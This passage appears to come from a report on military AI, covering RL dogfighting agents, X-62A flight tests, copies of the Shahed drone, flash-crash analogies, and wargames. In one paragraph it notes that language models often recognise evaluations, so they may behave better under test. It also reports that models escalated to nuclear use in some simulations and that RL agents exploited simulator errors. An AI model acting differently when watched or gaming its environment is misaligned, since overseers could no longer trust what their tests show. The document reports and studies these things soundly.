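The agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, which is systematic trial and error. At each step the agent receives numbers describing both aircraft and chooses how to move the stick, rudder and throttle. The simulator works out where the aircraft go next and gives the agent a score. At first the agent flies almost at random. After each fight, the training software adjusts the agent's weights to make it more likely to repeat actions that came before a high score.

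An agent that flies at random almost never gets an opponent into a two-degree cone, so it would have hardly any scores to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards and penalties, such as a reward for approaching from behind and a penalty for flying too low. DeMay and colleagues warn that such rewards often encourage unintended behaviour. Lockheed's team gave the reward for approaching from behind to only one of its agent's three sub-programs, and the other two learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

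The agents also need opponents. DeMay's laboratory had each new version of its agent fight a pool of older versions, and added it to the pool once it won often enough. The Go program KataGo learned in much the same way, and a simple trick could still beat it.

A learning agent also tends to find the places where the simulator is wrong. Suppose that 1,000 manoeuvres all win 50% of real fights, but the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount, typically about five percentage points. The manoeuvre that looks best will appear to win about 66% of the time. An agent that searches all 1,000 will choose it, and its developers will overestimate its win rate by about 16 points. A pilot who compared only ten manoeuvres in the same simulator would overestimate the one that looked best by about eight points. A more thorough search therefore produces a larger overestimate, and reinforcement learning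 searches very thoroughly.

The early simulations in DARPA's follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution, had an error of this kind. The agents consistently beat human pilots, but the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent could make turns that would have damaged a real F-16 without penalty. Engineers added structural limits before any agent flew a real aircraft.

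Developers can reduce the problem by training agents in many slightly different simulators. If they scored the 1,000 manoeuvres by averaging the results of 25 simulators with unrelated errors, the best would appear to win about 53% of fights instead of 66%. Averaging would not remove an error that all 25 simulators shared.

Pope and colleagues found another weakness by accident. Identical copies of their agent, running on different types of graphics chip, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. These differences recurred 50 times a second and grew until they turned some of the agent's wins into losses. The team retrained the agent on rounded numbers. Patriot's failure at Dhahran also began with a tiny rounding error, but the team found this one on the ground, where it harmed nobody.

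### From the simulator to the sky

Agents first flew a real jet in December 2022, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The aircraft was the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force's Test Pilot School uses for experiments. DARPA had planned to try the agents on small drones first, but skipped that stage and saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The opponents and weapons in these flights were still simulated. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then ran the programme, said his team found no major problems but saw some differences from the simulated results.

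In September 2023 an AI agent flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the tests the first of their kind. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles an hour.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to the Air Force's own release, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The Pentagon says those flights ran from December 2022 to September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights began, so the accounts differ on whether the total includes the dogfights.

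The changes average almost 5,000 lines a flight. The total probably includes safety and interface code as well as the agents, so it doesn't measure how wrong the simulator was. But the software used in the September 2023 dogfights was very different from the version flown the previous December, so the early flights were only partial evidence about the later system.

*Autonomy for the World*, a case study by Shield AI, whose agents flew the X-62A, describes one problem that the flights helped correct. Pilots found that an agent closed in too aggressively for a gun attack, and engineers retrained it to control its approach according to distance. The company says that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one." An agent trained in a simulator where damage rises as range falls would be expected to close in too aggressively.

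The test rules required aircraft to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet apart. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over. An older automatic system also monitored more than 200 limits and would return control to a pilot when the aircraft neared one, according to The Air Current. The Air Force says that pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights, which is good evidence that the agents flew safely within the rules. It is weaker evidence of how they would perform in combat, where an enemy would not follow those rules.

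The results of the 2023 dogfights are secret. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force and a strong supporter of the technology, said that December that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test." In May 2024 he rode in the X-62A, then told a conference on AI and national security that the AI had been roughly even with a very good pilot who had 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience (Defense One, 2024). An AI agent had won 5–0 in the simulator, and this result was closer to a draw, but the comparison is rough because the agents, the pilots and the rules had all changed.

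### Closing the gap, one part at a time

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the X-62A still lacked real sensors, contested conditions, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air-to-air combat. Tests since then have begun to include these.

In 2025, in a project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that dodge missiles. They trained the agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, then flew at least five of them in the X-62A. The participants told Aerospace America that the skills carried over to real flight. One agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose down, which left the crew floating in their seats. From the cockpit, it is hard to tell whether such a manoeuvre is a useful tactic that human pilots have missed or a trick that works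 only in the simulator. The flights could not show which it was, because the missile was also simulated.

The agents began using real sensors in early 2026. In earlier tests, a person had locked onto the target while the agent flew. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the X-62A's own software found a crewed T-38 training jet with an infrared sensor and intercepted it 27 times in eight flights. In July DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an F-16 from the standard fleet, with a pilot aboard who could switch it off. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said hard questions remained about how far to trust combat AI in the confusion of war.

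The Air Force is also testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), which have no cockpit and are meant to fight alongside crewed jets. It wants 500 autonomous aircraft by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). In November, two or more CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). A few weeks later, a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

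| Test | Aircraft | Opponent or threat | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Simulated | Pilot in a headset | Simulated |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Real | Crewed F-16 under agreed rules | None fired |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Real | Simulated missile | None fired |
| X-62A, early 2026 | Real | Crewed T-38 | None fired |
| YFQ-42A, late 2026 | Real | Digital target | Real missile |

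The third column has changed least. Flight tests quickly replace the simulated aircraft with a real one, but the enemy remains a computer model or a colleague. Large exercises should help, and the Air Force planned to include its new aircraft in one called Emerald Flag (Trevithick 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). Even there, other Americans play the enemy, and they can only guess how a Chinese squadron would try to fool the software.

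Repeated testing in one place can also mislead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that developers who keep adjusting a system until it passes a narrow set of tests may fit it to those tests, and so make it worse in conditions it handled well before. A programme runs that risk if it revises its agents after each flight over the same desert, against the same type of jet.

### Who checks the tests

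The Air Force both tests these aircraft and wants to buy them. In 1983 Congress created a separate Pentagon office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department.

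The cut did not end realistic testing, because the armed services still run their own tests. But independent testers matter more when much of the evidence comes from a simulator, because someone has to check the simulator too. The F-35 fighter could not complete its combat testing until the Pentagon had a validated simulator for dense air defences that no test range could reproduce. Building one took years longer than planned, and pilots did not finish the simulated trials until September 2023. A smaller office has fewer people to insist on waiting for that kind of validation.

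Tests can also mislead because some AI systems can often tell when they are being tested, and a system that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

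This finding hardly applies to the agents that flew the X-62A. Lockheed's 2020 agent converted numbers about two aircraft into control movements, and it had no information about tests or anything else outside the fight. It could still overfit to a test without recognising it, so Lockheed's team had to randomly vary the contest's usual starting positions in training to keep it from learning to win only from those positions. The finding matters much more for language models that draft plans or advise commanders, since they were trained on a great deal of text about military exercises and may recognise one.

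### What a rival can see

During the Cold War, each side could monitor the other's missile tests by listening to the radio signals that missiles sent their engineers about speed, fuel and guidance. Arms control treaties protected this access. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, barred each side from hiding test signals in ways that would impede verification. START I, signed in 1991, banned almost all encryption of these signals and required the two sides to exchange recordings. Its successor, New START, provided for exchanges on up to five launches a year until it expired in February 2026.

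A simulated dogfight sends out no signals for another country to detect. Copp (2024) reports in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* that the agents at Edwards train in classified simulators, inside buildings shielded against surveillance. Copp also reports that there was no sign that China had tested such agents outside a simulator. American officials could infer little from this about how good China's agents were, because China could have run billions of simulated fights without their knowing.

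Flights are easier to watch, but observers learn less from them than they did from missile tests. The X-62A carries two people, and its crew can switch between agents in the air. Someone watching from the ground would see an F-16 turning but wouldn't know which agent was flying it, or whether a pilot was.

The United States has published the less useful part of its evidence. It broadcast the simulated 2020 contest live, and the video had more than 440,000 views by 2022, but it has kept the results of the real dogfights secret. A foreign air force that relied on public evidence would know that an American agent had won 5–0 with perfect information, and might overrate the agent.

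The bargaining model shows why a hidden and unreliable test is dangerous. In the earlier example, the weapon gives B either a 70% or a 30% chance of winning, with equal odds, and war costs each side 15. Suppose B now tests the weapon only in a simulator, which always passes a good weapon but passes a bad one half the time. The weapon has a 75% chance of passing. If it passes, B takes the result at face value and puts its chance of winning at 70%. The correct figure is about 57%, because a third of the passes come from bad weapons.

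If A believes that B's test is accurate, it still makes the low offer of 15. B now rejects the offer 75% of the time instead of 50%, and in a third of the resulting wars it fights with a bad weapon. If A knew how lenient the simulator was, it would expect only 42.5 from the low offer, so it would make the safe offer of 55 instead, keep 45 and avoid war. B would then get a better settlement because of its false confidence. The danger arises when the simulator is too lenient and the rival doesn't know it.

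Visible tests can also mislead. At a 1955 air show, the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same few bombers past the crowd more than once, which encouraged American fears of a "bomber gap." Satellites and spy planes later showed how few bombers there were, but satellite images cannot reveal a simulator's errors.

### What simulation does better

A peacetime exercise in the 1930s could test only a few situations and could not rehearse some of the most important ones at all. Hefron said his agents had taught themselves to dogfight in "billions" of simulated runs. Before letting an agent fly, Shield AI expected it to win more than 90% of the simulated fights it began with an advantage and to lose fewer than 10% of those it began at a disadvantage. No air force could fly enough real dogfights to measure that. Simulation can also reveal failures early and cheaply, as it did with the graphics chips.

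However, a simulation is only as good as its assumptions. British planners in the 1930s assumed that each ton of bombs would cause fifty casualties. If they had used that figure to simulate a million raids on London on a modern computer, they would have got the wrong answer every time, and they would still have needed better evidence about the effects of bombs.

Engineers have that kind of evidence for flight. Anyone could inspect the software that modelled the F-16 in 2020, and specialists generally regard it as very accurate. When an agent finds an error in such a model, a test flight can expose the error within days.

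Other military uses of AI can't be checked this way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that an AI system built to warn of a nuclear attack would have to learn from simulated data, because there are no large records of real attacks. Its developers could test it on millions of simulated launches, but they would have no real attack to show them where the simulation was wrong.

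## Rapid copying: from the Shahed drone to AI guidance kits

An armed force can sometimes learn more about how an enemy's weapon performs by building a copy than by using a simulator. Iran's Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven drone, about ten feet long, that flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch and explodes on impact. American engineers copied it in 2024 to get a realistic target for air defence practice. Less than two years later the United States was firing its own version at Iran, and Russia was already building the drone by the thousand.

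### One design, three producers

Iran assembled the Shahed from existing technology, including an engine copied from a simple German one for light aircraft, according to Oman Observer's *The cheap drones shaping the war with Iran* (2026). An earlier drone of this family probably struck Saudi oil installations in 2019. The Shahed-136 appeared in 2021 (RFE/RL's *Return To Sender?*), and the first ones reached Russia by August 2022, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. About two months after the drone appeared over Ukraine, Russian officials travelled to Iran to finalise a $1.75 billion deal to make it at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan (CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*). Russia began producing its version, the Geran, in 2023.

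Nobody outside the Iranian and Russian governments knows exactly what the drones cost. TWZ's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?* describes leaked documents, of unconfirmed authenticity, which suggest that Iran asked for $375,000 each and settled for $193,000 on an order of 6,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* gives early outside estimates of $20,000 to $80,000 to make one. By 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence put the cost of making one at Alabuga at about $70,000, UNITED24 Media reports. Some of the apparent saving is Iran's profit, which Russia stopped paying once it made the drones itself.

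Output grew quickly. In 2025 Alabuga was aiming to make 25,000 drones a year and was probably making about 18,500, according to an estimate cited in Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026). Another Russian manufacturer also copied the Shahed, using Chinese engines, and called its version the Harpiya-A1. It built 2,000 in 2024 and contracted to deliver more than 6,000 in 2025, according to company documents described in Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help*. In October 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making 10,000 long-range drones of all kinds a month, including unarmed decoys (NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*).

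Russia also changed the design. The first Gerans navigated with an Iranian satellite receiver and, when jamming cut off the signal, a unit that tracked the drone's own motion. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the New York Times that Russia had since added better sensors and automated navigation and targeting, and that these improvements had reached Iran. In the summer of 2026 Russia shifted production towards the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5, which fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, because Ukrainian gun crews had become good at shooting down the slower models.

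The American version is called LUCAS, for Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System. SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, unveiled it in July 2025. CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) announced the first squadron that December, and the United States first used the drone in combat in the strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026. Published prices are $35,000 and "$55,000 or less," compared with about $2.5 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile.

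American officials are proudest of the speed, roughly 18 months from copying the Shahed to fielding LUCAS. But that count starts when the engineers began work. Measured from a weapon's first major use to the first copy, the Shahed does not stand out:

| Weapon | First major use | Copy by another power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Britain, September 1916 | Germany, in battle March 1918 | 18 months |
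| V-1 flying bomb | Germany, June 1944 | United States, test flight October 1944 | 4 months |
| Laser-guided bomb | United States, 1968 | Soviet Union, 1970s | Within about a decade |
| Shahed-136 | Russia, September 2022 | United States, in combat February 2026 | 41 months |

The V-1 is the closest precedent. It was also a cheap, pilotless aircraft that flew one way, and the United States copied it but never used the copy in combat. Engineers could copy simple machines quickly long before AI. The Shahed is unusual because a country under heavy sanctions designed it and two much stronger powers adopted it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, said that the United States had not copied and produced an adversary's weapon in this way since the early Cold War.

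### What spreads quickly and what does not

The Shahed spread quickly partly because its makers can buy many of its parts. Russia's version, the Geran, has a foreign engine, fuel pump, satellite navigation and chips, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's drone pipeline* (2026). Relying on foreign parts also gives suppliers some control over production. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judges that Russia could not maintain its pace of drone production without Chinese components (Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*), and Iran has had to smuggle in some of its navigation parts.

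Small AI computers have spread in the same way. Jamming usually defeats a piloted drone in its last few hundred metres, so manufacturers add a guidance kit, a small computer with software that processes the drone's camera feed. The pilot picks a target, the software locks on, and the drone can finish the attack without a radio link. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), Russia's Lancet attack drones use Nvidia Jetson modules, commercial computers sold for robots, to recognise targets in the final phase. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company Auterion would send Ukraine 33,000 such kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 a kit. Following a target that a pilot has already chosen is much easier for software than finding one under foliage.

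Openly released AI models spread fastest because anyone can download the weights. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the top research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta could not enforce them in China. In February 2025 the Chinese arms maker Norinco showed a self-driving support vehicle that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters later found a dozen PLA procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek. These notices show that the PLA wants to use DeepSeek's models, but not that its units can.

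ChatBIT's makers had only about 100,000 records of military dialogue to train it on, a tiny amount for a language model. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers linked to the Chinese military. They found that Chinese officers also complain of scarce data and worry that commanders understand too little about AI. Most of the articles were about integration, meaning connecting sensors, software and weapons so that one unit can tell another about a target in time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that academic articles can be a poor guide to what units do, but officers have little reason to invent these problems.

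An army at war collects the data that the PLA lacks. Ukraine's Avengers software scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Reuters reported in December 2024 that another Ukrainian system had stored two million hours of drone footage since 2022. Armies at peace cannot produce such footage themselves, but Ukraine can share its own with allies.

The United States has also taken longer to learn to use its copy than to build it. When LUCAS went into combat, the Pentagon's technology chief said the stock was "in the dozens" (DefenseScoop's *DOD's arsenal of LUCAS drones 'in the dozens' amid their combat debut*). By early November the Pentagon had delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to the Middle East that year, or about 130 a month, according to Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). Russia launched more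 than 38,000 long-range drones and decoys in the first eleven months of 2025, according to CEPA, a Washington research organisation. If 40% were decoys, the share Anokhin (2026) found for that December in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Russia was firing around 2,000 armed drones a month, about sixteen times the American delivery rate.

To launch on that scale, Russia built a network of fixed launch sites and fortified stores, one of which held more than 100 Gerans ready for a single wave, according to the Kyiv Independent. In October 2026, the US Army was still working out how its units would use LUCAS (Trevithick and Altman, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*, 2026). The Pentagon does not plan to open its new command for autonomous warfare until October 2027.

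### From small wars to great powers

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues argued in August 2026 that smaller wars deserve more attention because armies develop AI weapons there and the results reach the great powers. In their account, fighting in Ukraine speeds up development, and the lessons spread through cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Rivals see what works and spend money to match it, and the resulting arms race could make a great-power war more likely.

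They call it close to certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of AI-enabled weapons, but they leave open whether this raises the risk of great-power war. An arms race might raise it by making attack look easier, leaving less time for decisions or inflaming an existing rivalry. But they note that cheap drones in Ukraine have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured assaults, which favours the defender. Arms races also do not reliably end in war.

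The Shahed's history supports the claim that spread is "close to certain" for drones more than for AI. The design went from Iran to Russia, returned to Iran with improvements, and prompted an American copy, LUCAS, but little of what spread was AI. The original flies to fixed coordinates, and Horowitz told the New York Times in March 2026 that such systems tended to be either remotely piloted or "fire-and-forget." AI is being added later. Shield AI says the Pentagon chose its software to let groups of LUCAS drones coordinate under one operator, with a demonstration planned for autumn 2026 (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone*). Kempkey and colleagues make a similar observation about terrorism. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, but so far the cartels have gained human skill from conflict zones,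 not AI.

A 2025 law set aside $1.1 billion for American one-way attack drones, and the Trump administration then requested $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy and related logistics in the 2027 budget. It is hard to show that Iran's drone caused much of this, because the United States was already competing with China and might have bought autonomous weapons anyway.

Even a strong effect on arms racing could have a small effect on war. In one of the models that Kempkey and colleagues propose, the risk of great-power war is the rate of great-power crises, times the chance that a crisis becomes a war, times a factor for the instability that smaller wars add. If there is a serious crisis every five years and 2% of crises lead to war, the yearly risk is 0.4%. If smaller wars make crises a quarter more frequent, the risk rises to 0.5%. The increase matters a great deal because a great-power war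 would be so large, but the increase would be too small to detect in the historical record.

### Why some weapons resist copying

Most of this history fits Horowitz's theory that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much reorganisation it requires. A Shahed costs about as much as a car and a crew can launch it from a container on a truck, so a government can adopt it without rebuilding its armed forces. Launching hundreds in one night, mixed with decoys and timed to arrive with missiles, takes a much larger organisation, and few countries have built one. Most governments can obtain AI software cheaply, so the theory predicts that the need to reorganise, rather than cost, will hold them back. The Chinese officers' complaints fit that prediction.

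Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make a stronger case for slow copying. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy from stolen plans and captured examples alone. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships within a few years. China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive espionage, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the experience of the people who built it. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they applied similar reasoning to drones, including one-way attack drones, and pointed out that even rich countries had struggled to make or adopt them.

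The Shahed is evidence against the 2016 article, at least for simple drones. It is weaker evidence against the argument about complex weapons, because its designers left out nearly everything that makes a modern weapon hard to copy. Russia and the United States are also not ordinary imitators, because Russia paid for Iran's help and began with a large arms industry, and the United States has the world's leading aerospace industry. Hezbollah got the drone from Iran rather than developing a copy. Russia's production also illustrates the difference between simple and complex weapons. In October 2026, Russia was making 10,000 drones a month but had suspended production of the hypersonic Kinzhal missile because it kept missing its targets.

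How quickly a rival can copy military AI depends on which part it is trying to copy. A guidance kit resembles the Shahed because its parts are commercial and its job is narrow. A system that directs a whole campaign is harder to copy and closer to the F-22. It depends on secret data, links between many other systems, and staff who know when to overrule it, none of which a rival would get by stealing the model's weights.

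### What a copy reveals

A weapon that spreads quickly also becomes easier to judge. For example, SpektreWorks sells a target drone, the FLM 136, that lets air defence crews practise against something very like a Shahed (Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*). British planners in the 1930s, by contrast, had no German bombers to test and only had casualty figures from the previous war.

The bargaining model shows how much this can help. In the earlier example, where only B knows the result of its test, A gambles on the low offer and war follows half the time. Now suppose A owns a copy, and testing it reveals the truth about B's weapon 80% of the time. When the copy does well, A makes the safe offer of 55 and there is peace. When it does badly, A offers 15, and B fights only if its weapon is in fact good. The overall risk of war falls from 50% to 10%.

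The benefit shrinks as the copy goes out of date. A crew that trains against a propeller-driven target will learn little about a jet that flies more than twice as fast. Software updates that the rival cannot see make this worse. An openly released model is the exception, since everyone has the same weights. A rival can test the model as thoroughly as the military using it can, until that military trains it further on secret data.

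Having a copy of a weapon also doesn't reveal how many the other side has. Ukrainian military intelligence put Russia's output of jet-powered drones at about 3,000 a month in August 2026 (Aris 2026, *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*) and at 4,000 in October. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives 2,000. As the war with Iran began, an American official told Defense One that the US LUCAS squadron "could be 100 or 2,000." An Iranian planner who believed the higher number would have overestimated a stock of a few dozen by a factor of twenty or more.

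Each new owner also adds pairs of states that could misjudge each other. Two owners make one pair, five make ten pairs, and ten make 45. If each pair ran the same risk of war, going from two owners to five would raise the total risk unless copying cut the risk for each pair by about nine-tenths. This calculation overstates the problem because most pairs have nothing to fight about. Venezuela, for example, has received Shaheds from Iran but has no quarrel with most other owners. The pairs that matter are neighbours with an active dispute, and some of them will have neither the test ranges nor the analysts to learn much from the drones they own.

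Similar hardware also makes it easy to assume similar skill. Analysts believe that LUCAS navigates using a military version of Starlink or a similar satellite network. A Shahed owner could not see that system from the airframe or copy it. Russia has decoys, protected launch sites and crews with four years' practice. A government with 2,000 Shaheds but none of these advantages might think it was as strong as an opponent with 2,000 Gerans, much as French leaders in 1940 could take comfort from having more tanks than Germany.

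## Escalation at machine speed: wargames with people and with language models

A government that overrates its drones makes its mistake before the fighting starts, when it rejects a settlement. Governments made the same kind of mistake with the bomber, the tank and the guided bomb. Automated weapons could lead to a different one, in which two governments that want no war, or only a limited clash, lose control of the fighting once it starts. The usual worry is that these weapons react to each other at *machine speed*, too fast for people to review their actions.

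An exchange of fire between two machines becomes a miscalculation only if a government takes it for a deliberate attack and orders a bigger one in return, because until then nobody has decided anything. In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan mistook British fishing boats in the North Sea for Japanese torpedo boats and killed some of the fishermen. Much of the British public wanted war, but the two governments had days to exchange messages, and an international commission settled the dispute. After a clash at machine speed, governments might have only minutes to exchange messages.

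### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

No known war has begun with automated weapons shooting at each other, so analysts often borrow examples from finance, where trading programs have reacted to one another for decades. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the phrase "flash wars," which echoes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of US shares, already down for the day, fell about 600 points in five minutes, then regained most of the loss within the next twenty minutes or so.

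FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the timeline from the joint findings that the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published that September. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

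High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. If volume doubled from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000 only because the same contracts changed hands twice, the program would go from selling 900 a minute to 1,800 without any new buyers. In the 14 seconds before trading stopped, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

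At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME, the exchange that runs this market, halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The pause worked by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another and giving other traders time to notice that the price was too low. The original seller, the fund manager's program, kept selling until 2:51 while the price rose.

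The pause covered only one market. Buyers had also begun to disappear from the markets for individual shares, and some shares in large companies briefly sold for a penny. In June the SEC approved a rule for all US exchanges that stops trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within the preceding five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers later judged that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news were moving prices.

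### What carries over to weapons

Suppose two fleets have automated defences that answer every attack, and one fleet fires ten missiles by mistake. If each side's program fires back four missiles for every five it detects, the volleys shrink from ten to eight to about six, and the exchange ends after fewer than 50 missiles. If each program fires back six for every five, the tenth volley contains about 52 missiles, and by then the fleets have fired about 260 in total.

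Two programs ordered to fire back as many missiles as were fired at them would escalate, without either programmer intending it, if their sensors overcounted incoming missiles by a fifth. Recognition software can overcount badly, as Maven did in Ukraine. Speed does not change the number of missiles in each volley, but it affects whether anyone can step in. The governments would have more than a week to stop before the tenth volley if the programs fired one a day, but only a minute and a half if they fired one every ten seconds.

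The crash also showed how programs that each follow a reasonable rule can do harm in combination. Armed forces are less able than traders to find such combinations in advance, because each side keeps its software secret and can only guess how the other's will behave when it runs simulations.

The largest difference is that no authority can halt two navies the way an exchange can halt trading. The five-second pause worked because it applied to every trader at once. A fleet that paused alone would be exposed to the next volley, so both sides would have to agree to pause while under fire. This is one reason some analysts have proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. The sinking of a ship also cannot be undone, whereas exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades of 6 May.

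In other ways, weapons are less dangerous than trading programs. Missiles take minutes to reach a distant target, and an American destroyer carries no more than 96 launch cells, which it cannot easily reload at sea. Two fleets would run out of missiles long before a hundredth volley. The most likely result of a runaway exchange is therefore a short, very violent local skirmish. Leaders would have to send more forces to turn it into a war, and they would have some time to think first. This limit is weaker for cyberattacks, which do not use up ammunition in the same way, and for any plan that launches a wider retaliation automatically.

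### Wargames with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame with human players in which AI and autonomous systems were widespread. The players could choose how much autonomy their systems had, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation.

Players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. Letting a machine fire without human approval makes a threat harder to dismiss, much as a driver in a game of chicken gains by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. But the player also gives up some ability to stop. RAND's researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a program may not recognize a pause in shelling as a possible offer to de-escalate.

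RAND called the study exploratory. A single game can show that unintended escalation is possible, but not how likely it is. It also cannot show that autonomy caused the escalation, because there was no matching game without it.

For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through versions of the same crisis. In one version the enemy shot down a drone, and in another it shot down a crewed aircraft. Players who had lost a drone retaliated less. The rest of the scenario stayed the same, so the type of aircraft is the best explanation. Lin-Greenberg calls the effect "remote-controlled restraint."

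One real crisis looks similar. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iran, then called them off, saying the deaths they would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have had other reasons too, but he said at the time that it would have made a big difference if a person had been aboard.

RAND's result and Lin-Greenberg's are compatible. In Lin-Greenberg's games, people decided how to respond to the loss of an aircraft, and knowing that nobody had died gave them a reason to hold back. An automated system that responds within seconds leaves people no time for that restraint. So the loss of a drone may calm a crisis only if a person decides how to respond.

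Drones could still cause more clashes overall, because governments risk them more freely. Suppose a country loses two crewed aircraft a year and retaliates 40% of the time, or 0.8 times a year on average. If it replaced them with drones, lost ten a year and retaliated only 10% of the time, it would retaliate once a year on average.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

Wargames with expert players are slow and expensive, so most are run only a few times. Language models can play hundreds of games in hours. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one of the first large studies, tested five models. According to *Discover* magazine, the same model played every country in a game. All five escalated in patterns the researchers found hard to predict, and in some cases used nuclear weapons. The models tested, which included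 GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation at King's College London, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides wrote an assessment, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

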